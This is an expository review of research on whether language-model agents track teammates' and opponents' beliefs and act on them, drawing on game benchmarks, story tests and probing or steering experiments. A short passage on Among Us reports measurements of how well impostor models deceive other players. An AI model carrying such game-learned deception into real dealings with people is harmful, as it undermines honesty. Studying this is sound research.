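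The largest study of this kind, a benchmark in Mirakhor's master's thesis *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), covers 21 models and 8,718 games of Among Us. In the game, crewmates do tasks on a spaceship while one or two hidden impostors kill them. Players hold meetings to discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. Before and after each discussion, the harness prompts every living player for the probability that each other player is an impostor, and Mirakhor scores the answers against the true roles.

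When different models played against each other, a model's rating as a crewmate correlated with the accuracy of its beliefs at *r* = 0.81. Mirakhor says the result holds under two other standard rating systems, but the correlation falls to 0.44 and 0.48. Crewmates' tendency to vote for the same target correlated with the rating about as strongly (0.83), as one might expect, because a correct suspicion is useless in this game unless others vote the same way.

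An impostor's rating correlated only weakly with its ability to lower suspicion of itself (0.22). In games between copies of one model, impostors were on average more suspected after meetings than before, whichever model was used. Those that won did so by killing and surviving, but without the elicited beliefs, their wins could have looked like skilled deception.

Detection does not seem to be solved, although Mirakhor says it is. In games between copies with two impostors, average skill (1 − *C*) was 0.75 with four crewmates and 0.78 with five. A crewmate who knew only the number of impostors and suspected everyone equally would score 0.75 to 0.78 at a first meeting held after at most one death. With one impostor, the models did clearly better than that, at 0.87 and 0.88.

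The beliefs were well calibrated in games between different models, meaning that about 70% of the players given a probability of 0.7 were impostors. The average gap between the stated probability and the actual share of impostors was at most 0.018. But an agent that always stated the overall share of impostors would have a gap of only about 0.022, so good calibration doesn't mean that an agent can tell impostors from other players.

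### Why stronger models do better at both

Both studies compare models, and models differ in much more than their beliefs about teammates. A stronger model is better at following the rules, remembering what happened, calculating risks and writing clear explanations. This alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose belief accuracy and game score each correlate with general ability at 0.87 and have nothing else in common. They will then correlate with each other at:

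0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 0.76

That is the figure from Hanabi, with no effect of beliefs on play at all.

Good play could also make stated beliefs more accurate. In a team of copies, a model that gives sensible hints also receives them, and sensible hints are easier to interpret, which raises its first-order score. Even if accuracy did cause success, these correlations could not show that writing beliefs down helps, because every agent in both studies had to state its beliefs. Testing that would require comparing how the same model plays with and without being asked to state them.

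Comparing rounds instead of models is a better test because the result depends less on general ability. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) found that, in most of the repeated games it studied, correctly identifying the opponent's strategy went with better actions, although it was not strictly necessary for them. However, some rounds offer clearer evidence about the opponent, which could make both the belief and the action easier to get right.

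### Changing the beliefs while keeping the model

In Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, the hider and the seeker each choose one of two places. The seeker wins if their choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 its opponent's true beliefs, it chose the best action 96.3% of the time, up from 66.7%, over 54 decisions in each condition. So accurate beliefs can help a model a great deal, at least against an opponent.

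GPT-5.4's forecasts of the opponent's next move did not clearly improve when it had to work out those beliefs for itself. Their mean squared error was 0.059 when it stated the opponent's belief first and 0.064 when it did not, a difference well within chance. The beliefs it stated were less accurate than a constant answer of 50% (an error of 0.027 against 0.013). A model can also play better without stating accurate beliefs. Training the small model Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves improved its results against the opponent it had trained on, but its belief reports were still less accurate than the constant answer.

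Gao and colleagues also kept the model fixed in their Werewolf games, but they compared agents with and without role estimates rather than agents whose estimates differed in accuracy.

In Hanabi, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, varied who does the tracking. They tested 17 models, mostly from 2025, with up to three prompts:

- **Watson** gives the state of the game, including what hints have directly told each player.
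- **Sherlock** adds the game engine's list of what each card could still be, strategic advice and an instruction to calculate probabilities.
- **Mycroft** removes the engine's deductions. The agent has to write down what every player knows about their cards, and it sees its own notes again on its next turn.

The notes in the Mycroft prompt are a belief field about what teammates know. Ramesh and colleagues tried this prompt on four of the best reasoning models, and all four scored lower than with the Sherlock prompt. Out of 25 points, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 3.7, Grok-3-mini lost 2.1 and o3 lost 1.2. A judge model compared the notes from two of these models with the engine's deductions, and rated Grok-3-mini's at 0.46 and o4-mini's at 0.25. Grok-3-mini also scored more points than o4-mini with the Mycroft prompt (14.9 against 11.3).

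We would expect this pattern if tracking errors lowered scores. But the comparison covers only two models, and with Mycroft the agent also writes more and reads more of its own earlier text.

Correct information didn't always help. In ten runs of a single five-player deal, Grok-3-mini averaged 14.5 with a prompt from an earlier benchmark and 15.4 when Ramesh and colleagues deleted the list of possible cards from it. With the Sherlock prompt, which includes the list and an instruction to calculate with it, the model averaged 16.1. These differences are small, but they suggest that the model made little use of the list without that instruction. Among models without a reasoning trace, all but one scored lower with Sherlock than with Watson, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost about four points. The strategic advice or the instruction to calculate could have caused these drops, since Sherlock adds both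 along with the deductions.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, argue that accuracy is the wrong test for deciding whether a team should act on its beliefs. Their first reason is the cost of mistakes. Suppose that acting on a correct belief gains one unit compared with not acting on it, and acting on a wrong one loses *L* units. At accuracy *a*, the average gain is *a* − (1 − *a*)*L*, so acting pays only if:

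*a* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

If a mistake loses as much as a success gains, an agent must be right more than half the time for acting on its beliefs to help. If a mistake loses three times as much, the threshold is 75%. Beaumaster and Schrater studied a version of Hanabi in which each player has a hidden convention for what hints mean, and a teammate who assumes the wrong convention may cause a misplay. They inserted errors at a set rate and found that acting on beliefs about these conventions helped above 62% accuracy when the team had five lives, but only above 85% when it had one.

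Their second reason is that agents may make the same mistakes, which can change how often the team fails even if each agent's accuracy stays the same. Suppose two agents are each wrong 20% of the time. If the team fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4% of the time when their errors are independent and 20% of the time when they are always wrong together. If the team needs both to be right, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% of the time with shared ones.

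Hanabi with several lives is mostly of the first kind, since one player who understands a teammate can make up for others who don't. Beaumaster and Schrater showed language models the opening rounds of 250 games and asked which convention each player used. A program then acted on the answers, so the models' stated beliefs were always used. The table covers only players who had received a hint, because a hint is the only evidence of a player's convention.

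| Three observers | One observer wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 15.8% | 3.4% |
| Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9.0% | 0.15% |
| Different Claude models | 17% | 7.5% | 0.5% |

Moving from GPT-5.4-mini to Opus 5.5 cut individual errors by about two thirds, but cut joint errors, where every team member is wrong, by less than half. Most of the remaining mistakes were ones that every copy made. The mixed team was less accurate than the Opus team, but its members were all wrong together less often. The problem with identical agents therefore also affects their beliefs about a third player.

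Judging teams by the accuracy of their beliefs led to errors in both directions. In Hanabi, five language-model teams passed on accuracy but did worse than a team using only hints safe under either convention. In another task, a program assigned work to 12 workers based on a model's beliefs about their hidden rules. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right about only half of them, far below the accuracy thresholds of 66% to 78%, but acting on its beliefs still helped at every cost level tested. Only about 1% of its mistakes were the expensive kind.

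Beaumaster and Schrater propose estimating the benefit directly. They replay games with chosen errors inserted to learn what each wrong belief costs, and how much that changes when a second belief is wrong too:

expected benefit ≈ benefit if all beliefs are right + Σ P(*u* wrong) × effect of *u* + Σ P(*u* and *v* wrong) × extra effect of the pair

Here *u* and *v* are individual beliefs, and the effects are usually negative. Across 57 combinations of team, task and cost, this rule approved no clearly harmful team in any of 20 random splits of the data, while the accuracy rule approved 3.2 per split. The rule was developed on those same combinations, but it also beat the accuracy rule in two tests on other sources of beliefs. It requires a simulator that allows false beliefs to be inserted.

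### How well do current models track beliefs?

The newest results suggest that frontier models are fairly good at first-order beliefs and unreliable at higher-order ones. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) argues that older tests overstated how deeply models reason. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" seems to require fourth-order reasoning, but if all four watched the cake move together, that one event answers it. In one earlier benchmark, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions needed a separate event for each layer of belief.

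You and colleagues wrote questions that all do. The table shows the percentage of the 200 questions at each order that each model answered correctly.

| Model | First-order | Second-order | Third-order | Fourth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 |

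People also found the questions hard, answering 33% correctly in a small pilot, though they could not reread the stories. Many real teams will face easier cases, in which everyone saw the same event and knows that the others did. In harder cases, where teammates learned different things at different times, a second-order belief from GPT-6 Sol would be wrong more than a third of the time.

More reasoning may not fix this. When You and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol to think step by step, it still answered only 58% of the second-order questions correctly in the narrative half of the test. In Beaumaster and Schrater's Hanabi task, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens at maximum effort as at its default setting, but its accuracy about players who had received a hint stayed at 86.9%.

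## Why does a correct belief often fail to reach the action?

An agent needs only one correct belief to win every round of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always plays rock. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Adapt to Other Agents In-Context?*, had language models play 100 rounds against opponents of this kind. The models soon predicted that the opponent would play rock again, yet several of them went on choosing rock, paper and scissors about equally often. They had explicit theory of mind but did not apply it. (Riemer and colleagues call the two abilities literal and functional theory of mind.)

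Van Duijn and colleagues list three possible explanations for this gap. The model may be unable to work out a good response even with a correct prediction of what the other agent will do. It may have this ability but not use it, because nothing in the prompt leads it to consider the other agent when it chooses. Or its representation of the belief may not be connected to its choice of action.

The explanations call for different remedies. If the model fails to recall what it knows, a belief field should help. If it can't work out the response, it needs training, worked examples or a program that does the calculation. If the belief is disconnected from the choice, the model may fill in the field correctly but still ignore it.

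### An opponent that always plays rock

Each opponent played only rock, only paper or only scissors. Riemer and colleagues replaced the move names with neutral letters so the models could not rely on what they had read about the game. They measured regret, the average number of points per round by which an agent falls short of the best possible play. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, choosing at random gives a regret of 1.

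If an agent always acts on its predictions, each wrong prediction makes it tie or lose a round it could have won, which lowers its score by 1.5 points on average. An agent that is right 96.7% of the time should therefore have a regret of 0.033 × 1.5, or about 0.05.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it followed its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
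| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 70B predicted almost as well as the learning program but played no better than chance. However, the predictions came from a separate prompt, so they were not in the model's context when it chose its move. They may also be weak evidence of a belief about the opponent, because a language model can predict the next item in a long run of identical letters just by continuing the pattern.

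Riemer and colleagues then put a prediction of the opponent's next move into the prompt before Mixtral chose, which comes close to a belief field. The predictions were right 59% of the time when Mixtral stated them in answer to a question, and 92% of the time when the researchers took them from its next-token probabilities. Mixtral's regret was 0.68 with the stated predictions and 0.64 with the more accurate ones, although following them would have given 0.62 and 0.12. Without a prediction, the ordinary question-and-answer prompt gave a regret of 0.88.

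Including a prediction helped Mixtral, but the prediction's accuracy made almost no difference. This is what we would expect if being asked about the opponent changes an agent's play but the content of the answer has little effect. Even the benefit of including a prediction is uncertain, because Mixtral had its lowest regret, 0.54, when the prompt contained no prediction and the harness drew its move directly from the next-token probabilities.

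Riemer and colleagues also told a stronger model, Llama 3 70B, what its partner was about to do. The table includes a second game, Battle of the Sexes, in which both players gain by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. Against a partner that never changes its choice, the agent only has to copy that choice. The two games award different points, so the columns are not comparable.

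| What the prompt added | Regret in rock, paper, scissors | Regret in Battle of the Sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.44 | 1.39 |
| The model's own written prediction | 0.26 | 1.61 |
| The partner's actual next move | 0.24 | 1.34 |
| The actual move and an instruction to maximise reward | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| The same, but without the history of earlier rounds | 1.28 | 2.06 |
| Three worked examples of good reasoning | 0.12 | 0.53 |

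In the fifth row, the model knew its opponent's move and had a table of the points for every combination of moves, yet without the history it did worse than random play. It apparently could not work out the best response from the table and had been relying on which moves had won earlier rounds. With the history but no points table, its regret was only 0.10.

The worked examples helped more than the partner's actual move did, which also suggests that the model needed to learn how to respond. But the benefit was narrow, because the same method raised regret from 1.00 to 2.77 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the third game in the study.

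These models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones can do much better. GPT-5.4 did so in hide-and-seek once Xie and colleagues told it what its opponent actually believed. But that game has only two options and a simple rule for winning, so the best response is easy to find.

### One story, three questions

A dataset of short stories separates knowing what someone believes from predicting what that person will do. In one story from Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions, each with two options:

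1. **Mental state:** Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
2. **Behaviour:** Will Mary pay for the chips or report the mould? (She will pay.)
3. **Judgement:** Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The story never mentions what Mary sees or thinks, so the reader has to know that nobody can see inside a sealed can. To predict what Mary will do, the reader must then set aside their own knowledge of the mould, which she lacks. Similarly, in the three-room search, A may correctly state that B doesn't know room 2 is empty and still expect B to avoid it.

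Gu and colleagues had language models generate 3,600 such stories and kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged valid. They then tested 21 models. Several, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, answered more than 95% of the mental-state questions correctly but scored at least 30 points lower on the behaviour questions. Only o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored above 80% on behaviour (84.1%).

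Some scores were far below the 50% that guessing would give. GPT-3.5 predicted behaviour correctly in only 7.6% of stories, nearly always choosing instead what someone who knew the secret would do. Its own knowledge of the story, or the prominence of the mould in it, must have led it to the wrong answer. Gu and colleagues found that people who read the same stories answered more consistently across the three questions, even though opening a story with mould may lead readers to expect that the mould will matter.

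The high scores on mental states also need some caution, because the main character is unaware of the secret in every story. A model that always answered "No" would get every mental-state question right. To show that a model tracks awareness, the dataset would also need stories in which Mary knows about the mould. Van Duijn and colleagues describe such tests with other stories, where models tended to apply false-belief reasoning to characters whose beliefs were true because the story resembled a classic false-belief test.

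### Reminders and scratchpads

If the model has the belief that Mary is unaware but fails to retrieve it, a reminder should help. Gu and colleagues had the model answer the mental-state question, then included that question and the model's answer in the prompt for the next question. Because the answer is the model's own, this reminder can't supply a missing belief. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on behaviour from 49.5% to 82.8%.

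Saxena, Janzen and Maaß repeated the test on three open models in October 2026 (*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, 2026).

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Behaviour with reminder | Judgement | Judgement with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 28.9% | 63.2% | 26.2% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.4% | 50.7% | 62.0% | 74.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 100% | 69.6% | 74.8% | 3.1% | 17.6% |

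With the reminder, Llama's behaviour score more than doubled to 63.2%, which is the best evidence here that a model can have a belief and fail to use it until prompted. But that score is not much above the 50% expected from guessing. A model that knew 26% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same. The reminder mostly stopped Llama from systematically choosing the wrong answer, but Llama was still unreliable.

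Saxena and colleagues also did not test a reminder that was irrelevant or contained the wrong answer. Another result suggests that stating the belief may not be necessary to improve accuracy on the behaviour question. When they showed Llama a similar story with that question already answered, its accuracy rose to 66.0%, slightly higher than with the reminder. The correct answer is always what an unaware person would do, so the model may have copied the pattern. Its accuracy on the judgement question fell from 26.2% to 14.0%, so it probably had not become better at reasoning about Mary.

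Saxena and colleagues also tested a belief scratchpad, which looks more like a belief field than the reminder does. They ran it on different datasets, so the two methods cannot be compared directly. Hi-ToM covers nested beliefs, OpenToM covers characters' attitudes and perspectives in longer stories, and DynToM covers how a character's mental state changes over five scenes.

| Dataset | Added to the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-oss-20B |
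|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | List of things to track | 41.4% → 43.0% | 40.7% → 43.8% | 32.6% → 34.8% |
| OpenToM | List of things to track | 42.5% → 45.8% | 40.5% → 40.4% | 35.6% → 35.8% |
| DynToM | Table of the model's own answers about each scene | 19.7% → 20.8% | 35.7% → 38.4% | 13.0% → 14.3% |
| DynToM | Table of correct answers about each scene | 19.7% → 22.0% | 35.7% → 42.2% | 13.0% → 14.5% |

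The gains are small, but the first two rows don't really test a belief field. In those rows, the scratchpad was a list of headings, such as beliefs, emotions and intentions, with an instruction to consider them. Saxena and colleagues scored each answer by the probability the model gave it, so the model never wrote anything under the headings. This scoring also kept GPT-oss-20B from producing its usual reasoning trace.

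In the DynToM version, the model first answered questions about the character's belief, emotion, intention and action in each scene. Code put these answers in a table, which the model was given with the main question. Even correct tables helped little, and GPT-oss-20B stayed at about the 14% expected from guessing. The main question requires combining entries from several scenes, which these models seem unable to do even when they have the right information.

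In another method, the model wrote out who believed what at each point, with the evidence, before it answered. On the same Hi-ToM questions, this raised Llama's accuracy from 41.4% to 47.5% but lowered GPT-oss-20B's from 32.6% to 25.7%.

The reminder probably did so much more because it stated the one fact that decided the answer, and it was a short step from there to inferring that someone who doesn't know about the mould will pay. A designer could copy this by asking for the specific belief that the next action depends on, instead of a general account of the teammate's mind.

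### Giving agents the correct beliefs

In story-based tests, a model predicts what someone else will do, whereas an agent has to choose its own action. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether correct beliefs help with that choice. A language model coordinates helpers who fetch and place objects in a simulated house. The coordinator reads a full account of earlier events, but each helper knows only what it has observed or learned from messages. The coordinator can assign a task, send a message or have a helper explore. In one condition, it also receives a list of what each helper currently believes about the location of every object.

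In the second task, five people must fit five meetings into sixteen time slots, and moving an existing commitment can add a penalty. Two people learn that one of their commitments can no longer move, and they tell either everyone or only one colleague. For each person, the model has to write the schedule with the lowest total penalty given what that person believes. The correct schedule for someone who missed the news may therefore use a slot that is actually blocked. In two further conditions, the model also receives each person's beliefs about the calendars, as text or as symbols.

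| Model | Household tasks completed (of 40) | With beliefs supplied | Correct schedules (of 335) | With beliefs as text | With beliefs as symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5 | 8 | 44 | 107 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 1 | 182 | 177 | 179 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22 | 30 | 299 | 280 | 302 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 232 | 259 | 283 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 | 39 | 335 | 335 | 335 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | 40 | 271 | 261 | 283 |

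Each model attempted each household task once per condition, so a change of one or two tasks could easily be chance. Qwen3.5-27B improved most clearly, from 22 to 30. When it had to work out the helpers' beliefs itself, only 63% of its answers were correct. It could coordinate the helpers reasonably well, and better information about their beliefs let it do more.

Qwen3.5-9B failed for a different reason. In 35 of the 40 episodes in each condition, it never assigned a task to anyone. It kept sending helpers to explore instead, so a list of their beliefs about where things were could not help. Yet when Yin and colleagues supplied those beliefs, named a helper and an object, and asked where the helper would look, it answered correctly 216 times out of 218. To answer, the model only had to read an entry from the list, not decide which object to fetch or whom to send.

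A simple program that prioritized the helpers' beliefs completed 42 of 43 tasks, while one that prioritized the objects' real locations completed 13. But a program that explored first completed 39, so prioritizing beliefs was not the only way to succeed. This may be why Claude completed 38 of 40 tasks although only 71% of its answers about the helpers' beliefs were right. Because it failed only two tasks, more accurate beliefs could not have improved its result much.

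Gemini's results are the closest parallel to Llama's with Mary. Yin and colleagues asked Gemini separately about beliefs and about where a particular helper would look. It got every belief right at 203 of the 218 points they tested, but gave the wrong place at 26 of those 203. As with Llama, putting the beliefs in the prompt helped, and Gemini then made no mistakes. So a strong model can also state a correct belief when asked and fail to use it when answering a related question.

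In the calendar task, Claude had a different difficulty. On one set of stories, it described all 455 beliefs about calendars correctly but found the lowest-cost schedule in only 309 cases. Claude did better when given the beliefs, but many of its schedules were still wrong. When the beliefs were given as text, 43 of its 76 incorrect schedules satisfied every constraint the person knew about but had a higher cost than necessary. In those cases, Claude had understood the person's point of view but failed to optimise the schedule.

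A high score on this task is also weak evidence that a model used anyone's beliefs. In 466 of the 485 cases in one comparison, the best schedule given the real calendars was also the best from the person's point of view. In the other 19, a false belief made a better schedule seem possible, so the model had to use the belief to answer correctly. Gemini got all 19 right, Qwen3.5-27B got 13, Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol got 10 each, and the two smaller Qwen models got none. These 19 cases come from only six calendar problems, but they test whether a model uses beliefs in its choices far better than the overall scores do.

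### A system that calculates its moves from beliefs

If language models struggle to turn beliefs into actions, software could do it for them. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, August 2026) includes such a system, PCM-LLM, in a benchmark called MOSAIC. Two characters are in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains treasure. One character, Marie, knows which box it is. The other has ten rounds to work it out from Marie's movements, gaze, facial expressions and occasional answers, and to end up closer to the right box.

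Marie either helps or competes with the other character, and the prompt sets her order of theory of mind to 0 or 1. At order 0, she acts on her own preferences without considering what the other character will infer, so even when competing she should walk towards the treasure and reveal where it is. At order 1, she considers what her behaviour will reveal, so she should mislead the other character when competing. Changing the order should therefore change the outcome when she competes but not when she helps.

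Yan and colleagues ran 50 trials in each of the four conditions. The table shows how often PCM-LLM produced the expected outcome.

| | Order 0 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Marie helps | 90% | 84% |
| Marie competes | 92% | 70% |

None of the 11 vision-language models produced the expected outcome significantly more than half the time in any condition. Setting the order of theory of mind did not reliably change their behaviour to match it.

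These models had 1 to 14 billion parameters, and Yan and colleagues did not test larger or closed models. Many of the tested models failed at tasks more basic than theory of mind. The two LLaVA models rarely got a character to either box, and several others tended to choose the same box regardless of where the treasure was. With InternVL3.5-14B, Marie usually moved towards the correct box when she was helping, but the other character did not reliably follow her.

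The instruction was also weak. The prompt for choosing movements told Marie to match the complexity of her strategy to her theory-of-mind order, without explaining what the orders meant. A model that ignored the instruction may not have understood it, so the result is poor evidence of how a model would move after writing a specific belief, such as "he will think I am walking towards the treasure".

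One trial with Qwen3-VL-8B does look like a case where a belief did not affect the action. Marie told the other character which box held the treasure, and it acknowledged the answer. But its recorded preferences for the boxes stayed at zero, and its only step was towards the wrong box. Yan and colleagues attribute the step to the model's tendency to go to one side, since it made similar moves in other trials regardless of where the treasure was.

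In PCM-LLM, by contrast, beliefs influence the action because a program uses them to calculate it. The program stores beliefs and preferences as numbers, simulates several moves ahead and picks the action with the lowest expected free energy, a quantity that is lower for actions that reduce uncertainty or satisfy the agent's preferences. The language model handles speech and can affect later moves only by raising or lowering a stored preference.

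PCM-LLM's success shows that the task is solvable, and it fits Yan and colleagues' suggestion that explicitly coupling beliefs to actions may be enough for tasks of this kind. But it doesn't show that the other models failed because they lacked this coupling, since PCM-LLM also has a planner and precise spatial calculations, and doesn't use a language model to choose its movements. Yan and colleagues, who built PCM-LLM, present it as a reference point, not a like-for-like comparison.

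They also trained two InternVL3.5 models to imitate PCM-LLM's actions. After this training, both did worse when Marie was supposed to help, and the results were mixed when she competed. Imitating the actions evidently did not teach the models to choose actions that suit a particular partner.

### Is the belief disconnected from the choice?

A disconnected belief is the hardest of the three explanations to establish, because an experiment has to rule out the other two. The correct belief must be in the prompt when the model chooses, so the model doesn't have to recall it. The model must also be able to name the best response when asked directly. If its action still differs from that response, the belief is probably not guiding the choice.

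None of these experiments meets both conditions. Llama 3 70B had its partner's next move in the prompt, but its results without the history suggest that it could not calculate the response. Claude had the correct calendars in the prompt, but the optimisation may have been too hard for it. Gemini could use the helpers' beliefs perfectly once they were in the prompt, so its earlier mistakes more likely came from failing to retrieve them.

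The best hints that beliefs are disconnected from actions come from cases that required little or no calculation. Mixtral's regret barely changed when its predictions became much more accurate. In the small test of belief graphs described earlier, models usually overrode correct recommendations, although following a recommendation requires no further reasoning. Neither result is decisive, because Mixtral may also have been unable to work out the winning move, and a model may give less weight to an outside recommendation than to a belief it wrote itself.

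Van Duijn and colleagues argue that the decisive experiment would be to change an agent's belief inside the model during a game such as Hanabi, without explicitly asking it about other players' minds, and see whether its action changes. They knew of no such experiment when they wrote in October 2026.

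## Does the written belief drive the action?

Van Duijn and colleagues called for an experiment that would change a belief inside the model. A written belief is easier to change, because the harness can rewrite the field before the model chooses an action. If agent A writes "B will take room 2", an experimenter can have the harness replace this with "B will take room 1" and check whether A goes somewhere else.

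### What an edit proves

Let *o* be everything the model has received before the field, *b* the belief it wrote and *b′* the replacement. The influence of the replacement on an action *a* is the change in the probability of *a* while *o* stays the same:

influence = *P*(*a* | *o*, *b′*) − *P*(*a* | *o*, *b*)

The table gives made-up probabilities for A.

| Belief in the field | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
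|---|---|---|---|
| "B will take room 2" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| "B will take room 1" | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Influence of the swap | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the sizes of the changes, which is 0.5 here. It is 0 if the swap makes no difference and 1 if the two beliefs lead to entirely different actions. The distance can be large even if the agent doesn't respond sensibly. An agent that followed B into whichever room it expected B to take would score close to 1.

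A large influence proves that the text in the field can change the action, but not that the original text caused the original action. Suppose A goes to room 1 in 90% of runs when the field is blank, in 92% after writing its own belief, and in 10% after the edit. The edit lowers the share by 82 points, but A's own sentence had raised it by only two. Similarly, someone who picks a restaurant because it is close may then mention that it is quiet. Hearing that it is noisy tonight could change their mind, even though they didn't choose it for the quiet.

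An edit that doesn't change the action is also hard to interpret. The action may be a best response to both the original belief and its replacement, as room 3 is here, or the model may have good reason to doubt the replacement. For example, if the log shows that B has taken room 2 ten times in a row, an agent that disregards "B will take room 1" may be giving more weight to the log.

### Agreement is not influence

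The edits are needed because counting how often agents do what their beliefs recommend doesn't show whether those beliefs affect their actions. An agent can act in line with a belief that had no effect on it, or be influenced by a belief without following it exactly.

Gao and colleagues treat the 21% agreement in their Werewolf games as a lower bound on how much the agents used the role estimates, since it misses cases in which an estimate narrowed the choice or made an agent more careful. The witch, a villager-side player who can poison someone, may be such a case. With the estimates, witches used poison in 11 of 200 games, down from 29 of 200 without them, and poisoned someone on their own side 4 times, down from 22.

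Ignoring the top recommendation was also often reasonable. When only the villagers' side received estimates, the top suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time, compared with about 38% for a random guess.

The witches may still have been cautious simply because the prompt included estimates. Listing uncertain probabilities for every player might make any agent hesitate before an irreversible move, whatever the numbers are. Giving each agent estimates shuffled among the players would test this, but the experiment did not include that condition.

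### Beliefs inside the model and beliefs in the prompt

An agent may also hold information that it doesn't write down. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for such information in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B. The models played three kinds of game:

- a repeated game with two options, against an opponent that chose between them with fixed probabilities
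- a simple form of poker with three players and 20 numbered cards
- The Chameleon, in which all players but one know a secret word, and the one who doesn't tries to blend in

Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes to recover hidden facts, such as the opponent's strategy or card, from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before it chose an action. They also asked the model about the same facts in words. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers in four of the five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon. They could not train an ordinary probe for it, so they compared the activations with the model's representations of the candidate words.

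A belief field may therefore be less accurate than the information inside the model. But the comparison favours the probes, which were trained on hundreds or thousands of games with known answers, while the model had to answer in a single line without any examples. A probe might also combine records of the opponent's past moves into an estimate that the model never forms.

When the probes only had to match an opponent's moves to one of two known strategies, accuracy was above 75% for the larger models. It fell below 65% when each strategy also depended on whether the round was "blue" or "red". The models' internal estimates also responded less well to new evidence as the repeated game went on. By round 10, the correlation between changes in these estimates and the changes Bayes' rule prescribes had fallen to less than half its initial value.

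To test whether the internal information affects actions, Sobotka and colleagues steered the models by adding a probe's direction to the activations while the model ran. In poker, for example, they pushed the activations towards "the opponent has a high card". They counted a trial as a success if the model's action probabilities moved closer to those it gave when the opponent really had such a card. A random push would succeed half the time. Steering succeeded in around 70% of trials in the repeated game, but in only about 50% for gpt-oss-20B in poker.

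Sobotka and colleagues then wrote the probe's estimate into the prompt as text. This changed the action probabilities considerably, and they conclude that models are more sensitive to a written belief than to an internal one. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because the steering test measured whether actions moved in the right direction, while the prompt test measured how far they moved. The prompt test also had no control with an unrelated sentence, which might have shifted the actions too.

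One result hints that the content of the written belief mattered. In the repeated game, the models had a strong habit of choosing the option listed first. They often gave that option a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response to the opponent's estimated strategy, but when the second option was the best response, its probability was much lower and varied widely. Writing the estimate into the prompt raised the second option's probability in those cases. This isn't conclusive, because anything that weakened the habit would have done the same.

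Neither internal nor written beliefs consistently increased what the models earned. Supplied beliefs helped GPT-5.4 in hide-and-seek, but GPT-5.4 is a newer model, the beliefs were true, and the game was easier.

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) simulated human trust with three open models and found that the effect of restating an agent's own beliefs in the prompt varied greatly between them.

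### How much does an agent lose by not acting on its beliefs?

If A believes that B has an 80% chance of taking room 2 and a 10% chance of taking each of the other two, A should go to one of those other rooms. By A's own estimate, the team would then cover 1.9 rooms on average, compared with 1.2 if A also went to room 2. If A goes to room 2, its belief-action gap is the difference, 0.7 rooms. Knowing B's choice for certain would let the team cover two rooms every time, which would raise the average by another 0.1.

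Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, define these quantities in general. Let *q* be the agent's belief about the state *s*, *V*(*s*, *a*) the value it places on taking action *a* in that state, and E the average over *q*:

- belief-action gap = max over *a′* of E[*V*(*s*, *a′*)] − E[*V*(*s*, *a*)]
- value of perfect information = E[max over *a′* of *V*(*s*, *a′*)] − max over *a′* of E[*V*(*s*, *a′*)]

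Their sum is what the agent loses compared with one that knows the state and chooses perfectly. In the example, that is 0.8 rooms.

In the experiment, a single gpt-oss-20b agent with no teammates had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a 9-by-9 grid. The prompt showed the whole grid at every step. Okcu and colleagues estimated the agent's beliefs with probes and inferred the values from its choices. Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

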